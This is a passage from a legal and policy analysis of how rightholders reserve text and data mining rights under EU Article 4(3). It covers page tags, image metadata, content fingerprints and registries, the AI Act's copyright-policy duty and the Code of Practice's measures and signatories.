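| Robots.txt on images.example.org | No | Yes | No | No |
| TDMRep header sent with the photograph | No | Yes | No | No |
| Robots.txt on comments.example.net | No | No | No | Yes |

The newspaper's tag covers the stanza because the stanza is in the same HTML file as the article. But the tag isn't a reservation by the poet, because the newspaper has no licence from her and no authority to act for her. A tag with the value 0 wouldn't bind her either, because the newspaper can only give up its own objection.

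A developer usually keeps or drops the whole file, so if it drops the page because of the tag, it also loses a stanza that it may have been free to mine. If the newspaper sets no tag, and the poet has reserved her rights on her own website, the developer copies the stanza along with the article, and the file contains no sign of her reservation. Whether the newspaper's tag covers the comments depends on how the site is built. Many sites write comments into the page's own HTML, and there the tag would cover them too.

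### Marking part of a page

No standard in general use lets a newspaper reserve a stanza within an article and leave the rest of the article open. *Generative AI Opt Out Best Practices* (2025), from the news media standards body IPTC, makes twelve recommendations, and the most precise ones for web pages work per page or per address. TDMRep also applies to whole pages or files, and the IETF drafts attach preferences to paths and responses. *Technical TDM Opt Out Solutions*, from the German digital industry association Bitkom, examines seven solutions from a European Commission consultation. Bitkom considers none of them mature or widely adopted, and none marks a passage within a page.

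Publishers wanted finer control long before AI training became an issue. According to W3C's *Past and existing initiatives*, newspaper and book publishers' organisations proposed the Automated Content Access Protocol in 2007, which would have let a site forbid search engines from showing snippets of its text, or limit their length. The large search engines never adopted it. Google supports a mark called data-nosnippet, which a site can put on a single passage to keep it out of search previews. But Google still fetches and indexes the passage, so the mark only controls display and does not reserve any rights.

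A mark for mining would be easy to write, because HTML lets site operators invent attributes that begin with "data-":

```
<p>The storm reached the harbour at six.</p>
<blockquote data-tdm-reservation="1">
  (the stanza)
</blockquote>
```

Article 4(3) refers to the use of works, not pages, so a reservation for one stanza fits its wording at least as well as a reservation for a whole site. The mark also refers to mining, and the newspaper could add it with the poet's authority. But no crawler looks for it. Under the Hamburg appeal court's test, an automated process must be able to leave out the reserved content, and a developer can't program that for an attribute one newspaper made up. The mark would probably pass the Hamburg test if a standards body published the attribute. Under the Danish appeal court's test, scrapers would also have to look for it routinely.

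Even a standard mark could be lost early, because text collectors normally convert HTML into plain text, which removes the attributes. Common Crawl publishes its archive both as raw pages and as extracted text, and a developer who uses the extracted text would never receive the mark.

A sentence under the stanza, such as "The poet reserves text and data mining of this poem under Article 4(3)", would survive the conversion. It also arrives with the work, so the crawler doesn't have to search for a terms page. As with any prose notice, whether it counts as machine-readable is disputed. For a poet whose publisher will add a line of text but won't change its software, this is probably the best available option.

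A more reliable option is for the newspaper to store the stanza as a separate file with its own address, send that file with a TDMRep header and display it inside the page. The photograph already works this way.

### Metadata inside the file

A photograph can carry its reservation in the descriptive data stored in the image file. Picture desks use IPTC's fields for the caption, the photographer's name and the copyright notice. In 2023 IPTC added a data mining field from the PLUS Coalition, an organisation that standardises picture licensing terms. The photographer can choose from a fixed list of values to prohibit all mining, all mining except indexing by search engines, all AI training, or only the training of generative AI. The exception for search engines avoids the problem that TDMRep's designers ran into.

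The form of this field is hard to fault, because Recital 18 names metadata as a machine-readable means, the field mentions data mining, and its values have published definitions. A JPEG file usually stores such data before the picture, so a program could read the field from the first part of the file and stop the download there.

The reservation lasts only as long as the descriptive data stay in the file. Most publishing software opens the photographer's file, shrinks the picture to the size the page needs and saves the pixels as a new file, often in a different format. The descriptive data are lost unless the software copies them separately. Some platforms remove them on purpose, because they can include the place where someone took the picture. A screenshot never contains them. Dataset builders who resize pictures also lose the reservation unless they read it first.

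Article 7 of Directive 2001/29 gives some protection against this. It forbids people to remove "rights-management information", which includes information about the conditions of use, without authority. But the ban applies only to someone who acts knowingly and who knows, or has reason to know, that the removal makes infringement easier or conceals it. A platform that shrinks every upload to save storage will therefore usually fall outside the ban, while a developer who strips mining reservations from files and then trains on them is much more likely to breach it.

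Content credentials, specified by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), are a more elaborate kind of metadata. A camera or editing program writes a list of statements about the picture into the file, adds a hash (a short number computed from the file's data) and signs everything digitally. Anyone can then check who signed the list and whether the picture has changed since. One optional statement, now maintained by the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), covers data mining and AI training. The signer can allow each use, refuse it or set conditions.

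Open Future calls the specification mature and well documented but has seen little use of the mining statement. It considers the method valuable for media files in managed distribution, where each company passes the credentials on, but insufficient for the open web. Re-encoding also changes a file's data, so the hash would no longer match even if a platform kept the old credentials.

The Disruptive Competition Project calls the CAWG method "entirely unworkable" because others can alter metadata, routinely strip them, and cannot tell from them who owns the work. Alteration is a weak objection to signed credentials, since a check reveals it. Metadata indeed can't establish ownership, but robots.txt, which the Project prefers, contains no ownership information at all. Stripping is the serious objection because it will leave many copies without the field, but it doesn't show that an intact field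 is invalid.

### Identifiers computed from the work

The International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an ISO standard since 2024, is computed by software from the work itself, so anyone with a copy can compute it again without relying on anything attached to the file. An ISBN, by contrast, is assigned to an edition by an agency and can't be worked out from the text.

1. The software reduces the picture to 32 by 32 grey pixels, which removes colour, fine detail and any trace of the file format.
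2. It converts these pixels into measurements of the picture's coarse patterns of light and dark, and keeps the 64 coarsest.
3. For each measurement it writes a 1 if the value is above the middle value and a 0 if it is not.

The result is a string of 64 bits (ones and zeros). A copy in another format or size has the same string or one that differs in a few places. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* describes the code's other layers, which cover the meaning of the content, the file's raw data, and descriptive data such as a title.

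The code becomes a reservation only when someone attaches an opt-out to it. *TDM-AI*, by Posth and Richly, proposes a protocol (usually written TDM·AI) that binds a rightholder's preferences to the code. The protocol's makers described the process in a dialogue published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. A creator generates the code, attaches an opt-out and publishes both in a public registry. A developer computes codes for its training data, compares them with the registry and removes the matches. Rightholders can also state licensing preferences in the registry. In January 2026 Open Future praised the concept but noted that nobody was yet using the protocol in production.

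This approach solves the photographer's problem with the fan's blog, because the blog's copy has nearly the same code as hers. She can also change her mind by editing one entry, whereas she can't change the metadata in files that others already have. But the developer has to download the entire work before it can check, which raises the same doubt about the first copy as a page tag does.

Quoted text is also hard to match. The code describes all the text the software receives, so the code for the newspaper's storm page would look nothing like the code for the poem. A developer would have to split pages into pieces and compare each one, and four quoted lines may be too short for a meaningful code.

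### Wrong matches and wrong owners

Nobody can strip a fingerprint from a picture, but the fingerprint can change during copying, although Wolters Kluwer writes that it "cannot be removed, changed or otherwise altered". A tight crop or a large caption across the picture alters the coarse patterns and therefore the bits. The developer has to decide how many differing bits still count as a match. Allowing more catches more altered copies but also matches more of other people's pictures.

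Some arithmetic shows how quickly the errors grow. Suppose a registry holds codes for ten million pictures, and a developer compares them with 5.85 billion downloads, the size of LAION's dataset. If the codes of unrelated pictures were random strings of 64 bits, chance alone would produce these matches:

| Bits that may differ | Accidental matches |
|---|---|
| 0 | Practically none |
| 4 | About 2,200 |
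| 8 | About 16 million |

Sixteen million is under 0.3% of the downloads, and a developer could easily do without them. But the true numbers would be higher, because real pictures are less varied than random strings. Thousands of sunsets and products on white backgrounds share the same coarse patterns. Longer codes, which the standard allows, sharply reduce accidental matches. Matching by meaning would be a mistake here, because two reporters who describe the same accident write similar texts, and neither should be able to take the other's article out of the exception.

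A correct match can still lead to the wrong person, because the code identifies the content but not its owner. Forty newspapers may publish the same agency report, and any of them could register it. A museum could register its photograph of a Rembrandt, although Article 14 of the 2019 directive denies protection to plain reproductions of visual works that are out of copyright. Every similar photograph of the painting would then appear to be reserved. EARE (2026), which campaigns for broader mining exceptions, asks EU policymakers to strengthen accountability when someone opts out broadly despite unclear ownership. The request is reasonable, since people who make false entries face no consequences.

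A registry of free works could expose some false entries. *CommonsDB Feasibility Study (Part 1)* (Keller, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes CommonsDB, an EU-funded prototype registry for public domain and openly licensed works. According to Open Future's *CommonsDB Feasibility Study*, it contains over 250,000 declarations, each with a digital signature that links it to a verified supplier. When two declarations conflict, the system will alert the suppliers so that they can correct their records, and no central office decides who is right. This works for the libraries and Wikimedia groups that supply CommonsDB because they have no money at stake. Two agencies that sell the same picture might not resolve a conflict so easily.

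### The Commission's study of an EU registry

The European Commission has considered building such a registry for the whole EU. In its tender notice, *Study to assess the feasibility of a central registry* (2025), it asked for an assessment of a central or networked registry based on identifiers of individual works. The notice listed the contract's value as €300,000, and in April 2025 the Commission chose Capgemini's Spanish company and the Lithuanian firm Visionary Analytics.

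Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* reports that the consultants combined desk research with interviews, a survey and a workshop. They found existing opt-out methods "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented and, in many cases, insufficiently effective in practice". Developers complained of contradictory signals. The consultants concluded that a registry with fingerprints could be useful, especially where metadata are missing or unreliable. Preiss (2026), in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*, adds that they recommend a pilot before any wider rollout. This caution is justified because interviews and surveys can establish what people need, but measuring how often a registry's matches are wrong requires a working system.

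In the proposed pilot, a central search tool would link to the industry or national bodies that handle registrations. Wolters Kluwer describes how it would work.

- A rightholder computes the ISCC code, creates a record and declares the opt-out. A large publisher can send records in bulk, and an individual can fill in a form. Identifiers such as ISBN remain in use, and a record can include them.
- A developer obtains a file, computes its code and queries the registry automatically.
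- A separate check lists websites that have opted out, so that a developer can skip them before it downloads anything. It doesn't use the codes and works much like robots.txt.

The registry would not store the works, sell licences or decide who owns what. The study proposes procedures for complaints and disputes, which the registry would need because it would accept unverified claims.

The study sets out indicative cost scenarios, and STM's *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* concludes that the system would be expensive to build and maintain. If software needs a hundredth of a second per picture, it can compute codes for 5.85 billion pictures in about 16,000 hours of processor time, which costs around $800 at an assumed five cents an hour. Verifying registrants, handling disputes and keeping the service available for decades will cost far more. Spawning's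 private "Do Not Train" registry shows why long-term availability matters. It is now closed to the public, although by Open Future's account rightholders had submitted several million entries to it.

STM also objects that a registry would not make AI companies comply. That is true of every signal, but a public registry would at least let rightholders prove what they had declared and when. STM's community doesn't oppose fingerprints as such. Wilmshurst (2025), in *How the STM community is reserving its rights*, presents ISCC as one layer of protection alongside robots.txt and TDMRep.

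Creative Commons calls for an EU opt-out registry and an agreed standard in *Key Issues* (2026), partly because developers find it hard to determine a work's copyright status. The EU Intellectual Property Office recommended linked databases of reservations in 2025, according to CADE's *EUIPO study highlights legal gaps and policy needs*. The British government considered a "do not train" registry in its December 2024 consultation, but it has since shelved the wider reform after respondents warned, among other things, that opting out across many platforms and copies would overwhelm individual creators. A fingerprint registry addresses the problem of multiple copies, but an illustrator with 3,000 drawings would still have to register each one unless a collecting society did it for her.

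The Commission has not decided to build the registry. OPI's *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*, a notice from the Greek copyright office, says that the Commission will consider the study together with the EU Intellectual Property Office's work on copyright infrastructure. The Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) describes the registry as a complementary means and stresses the EU's obligations under the Berne Convention, which forbids states to make copyright in foreign works depend on formalities such as registration. A voluntary registry is compatible with the convention, but a rule that only registered works can be excluded from mining very probably would not be. A developer therefore could not treat a missing entry as permission and would still have to check for every other kind of valid signal.

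### Copies on sites without a signal

Suppose an illustrator enters a drawing in a registry and reserves the mining rights. A magazine with a licence publishes the drawing on its website without any signal, and a company downloads it from there to train an image generator. The company has lawful access, but the only reservation is in a registry it didn't consult.

The illustrator can argue, like any author whose licensee publishes a copy without a notice, that Article 4(3) concerns the work and not the copy. Her entry also meets the Hamburg appeal court's requirement, since software can look it up and leave the drawing out without human judgment. She has no better method because she can't configure the magazine's server. If the entry didn't count, her protection would depend on her licensees, which would make Article 4 harder to defend under the three-step test.

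An AI company will argue that a registry entry is not an "appropriate manner" of reserving rights, because no law names a registry that data miners must consult. If any private registry were enough, a small firm might have to query dozens of them, including some that have closed.

Other parts of the directive also help the company. Article 17 requires large platforms for user uploads to make best efforts to keep out works when rightholders have given them the necessary information, which in practice means matching by fingerprint, and it sets lighter duties for young, small services. Article 10 sets up a public portal at the EU Intellectual Property Office for works that are no longer on sale. The legislature therefore knew how to create a duty to match works and a central register, but it created neither for mining. The illustrator can reply that "such as machine-readable means" leaves room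 for methods nobody had built in 2019, and that a court needn't invent a general duty to monitor to hold that a company ignored a reservation it could easily have found.

Whether the reservation binds the company probably depends on which registry exists when the company makes its copy. In December 2026 there is no official EU registry and TDM·AI has little or no practical use, so an entry known only to the illustrator and a private operator should not bind a company that has never heard of it. But if she writes to the company, identifies the drawing and encloses the code, the company then knows about the reservation and has what it needs to find copies. It would be hard to call her notice inappropriate merely because the magazine's page lacks a tag.

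An official registry that anyone could search automatically and at low cost would probably bind developers who copied a work after its registration, even if they never checked. A court could treat it like robots.txt, as a known place that miners are expected to check. The Commission can't settle the question by opening a registry, though, and it acknowledges that the Court of Justice ultimately decides what Article 4(3) means. Until the Court rules or the legislature amends the directive, developers could still argue that a complementary registry creates no duty.

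Even then, the reservation might not extend to every copy. If the magazine prints the drawing as a small detail in a collage, no reasonable matching software will connect it with the entry. A court that accepts the registry because software can find the reservation there would find it hard to hold the company liable where software could not. Whoever sets the number of bits that may differ would then also decide how far the illustrator's right extends.

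## What the AI Act adds and the EU's planned list of accepted signals

Under Article 4, a miner that misses a valid reservation loses the exception, but the rightholder has to notice and sue. The EU's 2024 AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose AI models to look for reservations and respect them, and it puts a public authority in charge of checking.

### The duty in Article 53(1)(c)

Article 53 of the Act sets out the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which others can build into their products. Paragraph 1(c) requires providers to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and comply with reservations under Article 4(3), "including through state-of-the-art technologies". This duty has applied since 2 August 2025.

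Far fewer developers have this duty than rely on Article 4. Under the indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A firm that trains a small program to sort product reviews stays well below that. LAION has no such duty either, because it published a dataset, not a model. The Act also excludes models that serve only scientific research. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation duties in Article 53, but they still need a copyright policy.

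If LG Hamburg was right that "state-of-the-art technologies" include AI that understands text, a company that sells a leading language model but checks only robots.txt falls short of its duty, at least where a site's terms clearly reserve mining. The company could answer that the state of the art in crawling is what crawler operators have managed to make work across billions of pages. Nobody has tested either position in court.

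It is also unclear how well the policy has to work. Article 53 requires a provider to put a policy in place, which suggests that missing one reservation is not a breach if the provider took reasonable care. Under Recital 108, the authorities should not check training data work by work, which supports this reading. A policy that exists only on paper would hardly be enough, though, because the policy must be meant to "comply with" reservations.

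### Training outside the EU

Under Recital 106, the policy duty applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training takes place. The aim is to prevent providers from gaining a competitive advantage in Europe by training under looser rules elsewhere. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the recital does not extend the separate duty to publish a summary of the training content in this way. That probably matters little, because the summary duty applies to every provider on the EU market anyway.

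A recital cannot create a rule that the article does not contain, and Article 53 refers to complying with "Union law on copyright". EU copyright law does not govern copies made in California, so a provider that did all its copying there could argue that its policy has nothing to cover. But the article mentions reservations separately, and a crawler in California can read a European newspaper's robots.txt file as easily as one in Dublin. In other fields, the EU already attaches conditions to the sale of products made abroad. It bans cosmetics that a manufacturer tested on animals to meet EU rules, wherever the tests took place. The broader reading is probably right, because the narrow one would leave the provision with little effect on the American and Chinese companies that supply most of the large models.

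A provider in California that accepts this still has to decide whose reservations to respect. Article 4(3) has no residence requirement for rightholders, so an American photographer can reserve her rights under it too. The simplest policy is to respect the signals on every site.

### A fine is not a copyright judgment

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its powers, which include demanding documents, getting access to models, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for providers with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

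Rightholders have no obvious way to start this process. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint tool for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model. None of these is designed for a photographer who thinks a model's developer ignored her reservation. She can write to the AI Office, but the press release doesn't suggest that the Office has to act on her letter.

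The duty under the Act and the rightholder's claim under copyright law can also come apart, in both directions.

| Situation | AI Act duty | Copyright claim in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A provider with a careful policy misses one valid reservation while copying in Germany | Probably no breach | Yes |
| A provider ignores reservations while copying and training in the United States, then sells the model in the EU | Breach, if Recital 106 is right | Probably none for that copying |
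| A provider has no policy but copies only works it has licensed | Breach | None |
| A market research firm copies reserved articles in France | Does not apply to the firm | Yes |

Someone who sues for infringement has to show that the developer copied her work in a place where EU copyright law applies. A finding that the developer's copyright policy was inadequate doesn't prove that, but it could help her. For example, if the AI Office established that a crawler ignored robots.txt for six months, any newspaper whose server logs show that crawler during those months would have good evidence. A clean record with the AI Office is no defence to her claim, although in Germany it might help the developer contest damages.

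### The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice

Article 53 does not explain what a good policy contains, so the EU had independent experts draft a voluntary Code of Practice, with one chapter on copyright. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) by Communia, an association that campaigns for the public domain. The Code was due by 2 May 2025 but appeared only on 10 July, after several stakeholders had pushed back. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance.

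The recitals of the European Commission's Code state that following it "does not constitute compliance" with copyright law. Before copying anything in a member state, signatories also have to check that their measures satisfy that state's version of Article 4(3). A company that copies in Germany and Austria may therefore have to consider two statutes with different wording. The Code's copyright chapter contains five measures.

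Measure 1.1 requires signatories to describe the policy in a single document and to make people inside the company responsible for it. The Code only encourages them to publish a summary, so rightholders may never see the policy itself.

Under Measure 1.2, on lawful access, signatories promise not to get around paywalls or other effective technical protection, and to keep their crawlers away from sites that courts or authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as persistent commercial-scale infringers. The promise about pirate sites covers less than Szpunar would exclude under Article 4, since a new shadow library may operate for years before any court deals with it. It also covers only crawling, so it may not apply to someone who downloads a pirated book collection through a file-sharing network, even though that person has no lawful access.

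Measure 1.3 deals with reservations and contains two commitments.

- Signatories use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it, and any later version that the IETF shows to be workable for AI providers and content providers.
- They identify and comply with other suitable machine-readable protocols. A protocol can qualify because an international or European standardisation organisation has adopted it. Alternatively, it qualifies if it is state of the art, rightholders in different cultural sectors use it widely, and stakeholders have generally agreed on it in an EU process.

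The copyright rules leave open whether a robots.txt "Disallow" rule that doesn't mention mining is an express reservation. The robots.txt commitment requires signatories to follow the rule either way. But a rule binds only the signatories whose crawlers it covers, so a file that excludes only GPTBot does not bind the others.

This commitment does not clearly require signatories to honor the new policy token against AI training, because a signatory that treats the token as another bot's name still fully complies with RFC 9309. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed the Code, but their support for the token is based on their own announcements. If the IETF makes the "Content-Usage" rule part of a new version of robots.txt and shows that it works, all signatories would have to follow it.

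The two routes for other protocols are uneven. A protocol adopted by a standards organisation could qualify even if hardly anyone uses it, as long as it is "appropriate", while one from an industry group needs both wide use and general agreement. The Code also does not define standardisation organisations. A 2012 EU regulation counts only ISO, IEC and ITU as international standardisation bodies, which would exclude the W3C and the IETF, although both have shaped the web far more.

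Neither commitment covers prose notices. The Code leaves rightholders free to reserve their rights "in any appropriate manner", so a notice in a site's terms can be valid even if a signatory's crawler never looks for it. The Code also does not change how copyright law applies when a signatory uses material that a third party collected. A company that trains on Common Crawl's archive has not crawled the pages itself, so the robots.txt commitment does not obviously apply unless Common Crawl collected them on the company's behalf. But a valid reservation can still make the company's copy unlawful.

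Under Measure 1.3, signatories also publish information about their crawlers and how these treat robots.txt, and let rightholders subscribe to updates, for example through a web feed. This would help when crawler names change without notice. Signatories that also run a search engine are encouraged to ensure that a reservation does not directly harm a site's place in the search index. Mere encouragement is weak protection, given how much publishers fear losing search traffic.

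Under Measure 1.4, signatories take proportionate technical steps to prevent outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training content, and they prohibit infringing uses in their terms. Signatories that release open-source models only have to warn users about such uses. These steps may not be enough after *GEMA v OpenAI*, because the Munich court treated lyrics memorised in the model as a copy, even if a filter stops the chatbot from displaying them.

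Measure 1.5 gives rightholders an electronic contact point and a complaints procedure. Signatories must deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats an earlier one by the same rightholder. Collecting societies can complain for their members. For most photographers this is more practical than going to the AI Office, but the company decides complaints about its own conduct.

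### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Cohere and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

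Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe is taking the wrong path on AI. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not listed as signatories either. Several companies outside the Code let anyone download their models' parameters, so their training choices carry over into many other products.

The AI Act applies to all of them, whether or not they signed the Code. A company that hasn't signed has to show by other adequate means that it meets the duty, and the AI Office will presumably compare those means with the Code. Meta may therefore find it hard to defend a crawler that ignores robots.txt. It could more easily defend ignoring a protocol that the signatories accepted only through a process Meta took no part in.

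### Seven candidates

The Code gave the EU the job of organising general agreement on protocols other than robots.txt. The Commission started with a survey that ran from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. The questionnaire, which Open Future reproduces with its own answers, set out five steps: the survey, an online information session, a workshop on the Commission's draft assessment, a second workshop to reach agreement, and publication of the final list. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, the Commission will review the list at least every two years.

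The survey asked about seven protocols that the EU Intellectual Property Office identified in a 2025 study. Four were TDMRep, the C2PA mining statement, TDM·AI and Spawning's "Do Not Train" registry. The others were ai.txt, a Spawning file that resembles robots.txt; JPEG Trust, the JPEG committee's framework for signed image metadata; and Open Rights Data Exchange, a rights registry from the company Valunode.

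Respondents rated each protocol for maturity, technical feasibility, suitability for different types of content, resistance to tampering and use at large scale. They also rated how finely each one lets a rightholder distinguish between purposes, and estimated how many rightholders use it.

Because the candidates came from an existing study, the list was partly outdated and incomplete. Two of the seven came from Spawning, whose tools were no longer publicly available. The survey included none of the newer signals that operators put in robots.txt, such as Content Signals and Really Simple Licensing. It also left out the data-mining field that photo agencies can already fill in. IPTC, which maintains the field, said in its reply that it was well placed to help, partly because it had created one such mechanism.

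Organisations that disagree about most other things reported little use of some signals in their replies. Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026) put TDMRep's reported use below 3% and counted fewer than 50 images with a signed C2PA mining statement. It does not explain the basis for either figure, and Bitkom's more than 2,300 members include almost all of the large global technology companies. But Open Future, a think tank that supports machine-readable opt-outs, also found little or no use of TDMRep, the C2PA statement and TDM·AI.

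The agreed-protocol route requires rightholders to use a protocol widely, so a strict reading of the Code would rule out all seven. Publishers have little reason to add a signal that no major crawler respects, and crawler operators have little reason to support a signal that few publishers use. An official list could give both a reason to adopt one, but the Code requires wide use before a protocol can be listed. The Commission could avoid this problem by measuring use within a sector. TDMRep might then qualify for academic and news publishing, where most of its users are, though the Code's words "considering different cultural sectors" could equally mean that use in one sector is not enough.

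### The workshops and the missing agreement

*AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, a short account by the picture agencies' association CEPIC, reports strong disagreement in the survey. The first workshop followed on 2 June 2026, and the Commission had published a summary report by 10 June, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). The workshop didn't produce agreement. In September the Disruptive Competition Project reported that disagreement from all sides had led the Commission to delay the second workshop. As of December 2026 the EU has no list of accepted signals.

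The Project, which belongs to CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, objects that the Commission excluded technology companies' associations from the workshops. The Commission's call was open to associations of rightholders but had no category for associations of developers. Individual companies could still take part, and every signatory of the Code automatically received an invitation, so Google and Microsoft were hardly prevented from being heard. The exclusion affects small developers more, because they seldom have staff to send to Brussels and depend on associations to represent them.

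The Project wants the Commission to leave the matter to international standards bodies, especially the IETF, and says none of the seven protocols is fit for purpose. It argues that the Commission may facilitate an agreement but has no mandate to impose standards. It is right about the Code, which refers to an agreement between the parties. The proposal is also convenient for the Project's members, since they supply many of the engineers who write IETF standards, and robots.txt covers only people who control a website.

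Picture agencies have the opposite interest, because their images travel from site to site. CEPIC asked the AI Office to recognise IPTC metadata alongside robots.txt, TDMRep and C2PA, and not to treat it as a secondary standard for one sector. It said the news and photo industries have embedded rights information in files this way for more than 20 years. That is true of IPTC metadata in general, but the field for data mining dates only from 2023. CEPIC's argument that recognising existing tools would avoid delay is stronger.

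Open Future takes a position between these camps. It values TDMRep as one of the few protocols that refer to Article 4(3), but criticises it for offering too little choice between purposes. Keller, who responded for Open Future, also edits the IETF's vocabulary, so he too has a stake in one of the alternatives. Creative Commons told the Commission in October 2026 that AI companies don't respect even existing tools such as robots.txt. A list alone would not change that, although fines under the AI Act might.

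The four companies' announcement came while this process was stalled. Cooper complains that much of the press coverage left out the standards work and the policy debates around it. If millions of sites add the new token during 2027, it will be widely used, unlike the seven candidates, and the Commission may end up putting a signal that developers designed on its list. Rightholders would then have a signal that the largest crawlers respect, but it would cover only generative training.

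### What a place on the list would mean

The Commission's questionnaire describes the planned list as one that providers "shall comply with", both under the Code and under Article 53(1)(c) "more generally". Signatories accepted this duty by signing the Code. For other providers of general-purpose models, the duty rests on the Commission's reading of the Act. They could contest a fine by arguing that an agreement they did not sign cannot define their legal duties, but they would still have to explain which "state-of-the-art technologies" they use instead.

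| Who copies the work | Effect of a listed protocol under the AI Act | Effect in a copyright dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory of the Code | Has to respect it | Strong evidence that the reservation is machine-readable |
| Other provider of a general-purpose model | Probably the standard the AI Office will apply | The same |
| Company outside the Act, such as a market research firm | None | Evidence, but weaker for very small firms |
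| Research organisation relying on Article 3 | None for the mining itself | None |

The list would be strong evidence of what "machine-readable" means in copyright law, but the Court of Justice decides the question. A protocol with a published specification and official recognition clearly meets the Hamburg appeal court's test. It should also meet the Danish test, because once 21 providers have promised to respect it, at least the larger crawlers would have to recognise it.

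A protocol's absence from the list should count for much less. According to the Commission's survey, the list does not affect the right to use any other appropriate means. A protocol can also miss the list for reasons unrelated to its form. If the Commission rejects TDMRep because too few newspapers use it, a publisher in Hamburg can still argue that software can act on the signal. The developer would answer that it cannot be expected to support a protocol the Commission has examined and rejected. That answer is reasonable for a small firm but weaker for a company whose crawler stores every response header anyway.

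A list published in 2027 cannot make a signal binding for copies made in 2025, though a court might consult it when deciding what was technically possible at the time. If a later review drops a protocol from the list, reservations that use it don't lapse, because they rest on Article 4(3) and not on the list. A publisher would still be safest adding whatever signal has replaced it.

### Consent first, or objection afterwards

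A list would make reservations easier to use, but rightholders would still bear the burden of making them. Many rightholders want the law to require developers to get permission before they copy instead. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI that called for more transparency about training material and fair payment for rightholders. The resolution is not binding, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation.

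Parliament's legal affairs committee had already published a study in July 2025. According to Jones Day's *European Parliament’s New Study on Generative AI and Copyright Calls for Overhaul*, the study concludes that large-scale AI training goes far beyond the mining exceptions and that the opt-out does not suit it. When the Council of the EU gathered contributions from governments and stakeholders in 2024, a majority also considered that copying for AI training exceeds the exception, but opinions split on an EU database of opt-outs. The majority view carries little weight as legal interpretation, because contributors were expressing what they wanted and many had an interest in a narrow reading.

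The 2019 directive calls for a review no earlier than 7 June 2026. The Commission asked for general comments earlier that year and then ran a detailed consultation from 29 September to 3 November 2026. The European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis* lists the consultation's subjects as AI, piracy of live events, payments to performers and music producers, and scientific research. It raises the question of whether the existing rules need strengthening but proposes nothing. Szpunar delivered his opinion on the day the consultation closed, so hardly any respondents could have taken it into account.

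The case for prior consent starts from the ordinary copyright rule that anyone who wants to copy a work has to ask. An opt-out suits people who know about it and control where their work appears, but few illustrators do. When authors have never heard of Article 4, their silence doesn't show what they want. An opt-out default also affects prices, because a developer has less reason to pay for a licence if it can take similar material for free from everyone who didn't object.

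Biga defends the opt-out in a brief for the Lisbon Council, a think tank, and Meta funded the research. He argues that requiring prior consent would mean licensing every item, while the opt-out gives developers access and lets authors keep control. He warns that countries with strict rules will not get models that understand their language and culture. That danger is real for small languages, whose speakers publish less text than the largest publishers could license in a single deal. He also argues that copyright still protects authors when a model's output copies their work. But it doesn't protect them from new works that compete with theirs without copying.

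Biga describes the choice as a trade-off in which any rule that helps one side hurts the other. Transaction costs seem to matter as much as how the gains are divided. If a developer had to pay one cent for each of the 5.85 billion pictures on a list like LAION's, it would owe €58.5 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford but a university spin-off could not. An illustrator with 3,000 drawings on the list would receive €30, which might not cover the cost of finding her and checking that the drawings are hers. Requiring consent could therefore strengthen the largest developers and rightholders and do little for individuals, unless collecting societies handled their licences.

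That makes a third model attractive, in which developers may copy but have to pay. Szpunar's remark that a tariff may work better where licensing is costly lends it some support. Creative Commons proposes a levy that would support freely available information in general, without giving individual authors a right to payment. Most authors' organisations would dislike the absence of that right. A levy would also leave open whether authors could still refuse to have their work copied, which is what a reservation lets them do.

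Any of these changes would need a Commission proposal and then the agreement of Parliament and the member states, a process that took about two and a half years for the 2019 directive. The Court of Justice could change the rules sooner by holding that training is not text and data mining, because developers would then need consent under existing law. Szpunar advised against that reading.

Signals would still matter under a prior-consent rule, but a missing signal would mean that training is forbidden instead of allowed. A crawler would have to find a value that permits training, such as 0 in TDMRep or "train-ai=y" in the IETF's draft, before it could keep a page. The illustrator whose drawing appears on a magazine's site without a signal would be protected. A developer collecting old forum posts would have to leave most of them out, since few of the people who wrote them would come back to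 add permission.

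## What compliance requires of a developer

As long as the opt-out remains the law, a developer that copies works in the EU under Article 4 must find and respect rights reservations. Article 4 prohibits copying validly reserved works without a licence or another exception, but it doesn't specify how to find the reservations. The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The Code of Practice commits its signatories to some technical steps, though a careful developer does more than all three require.

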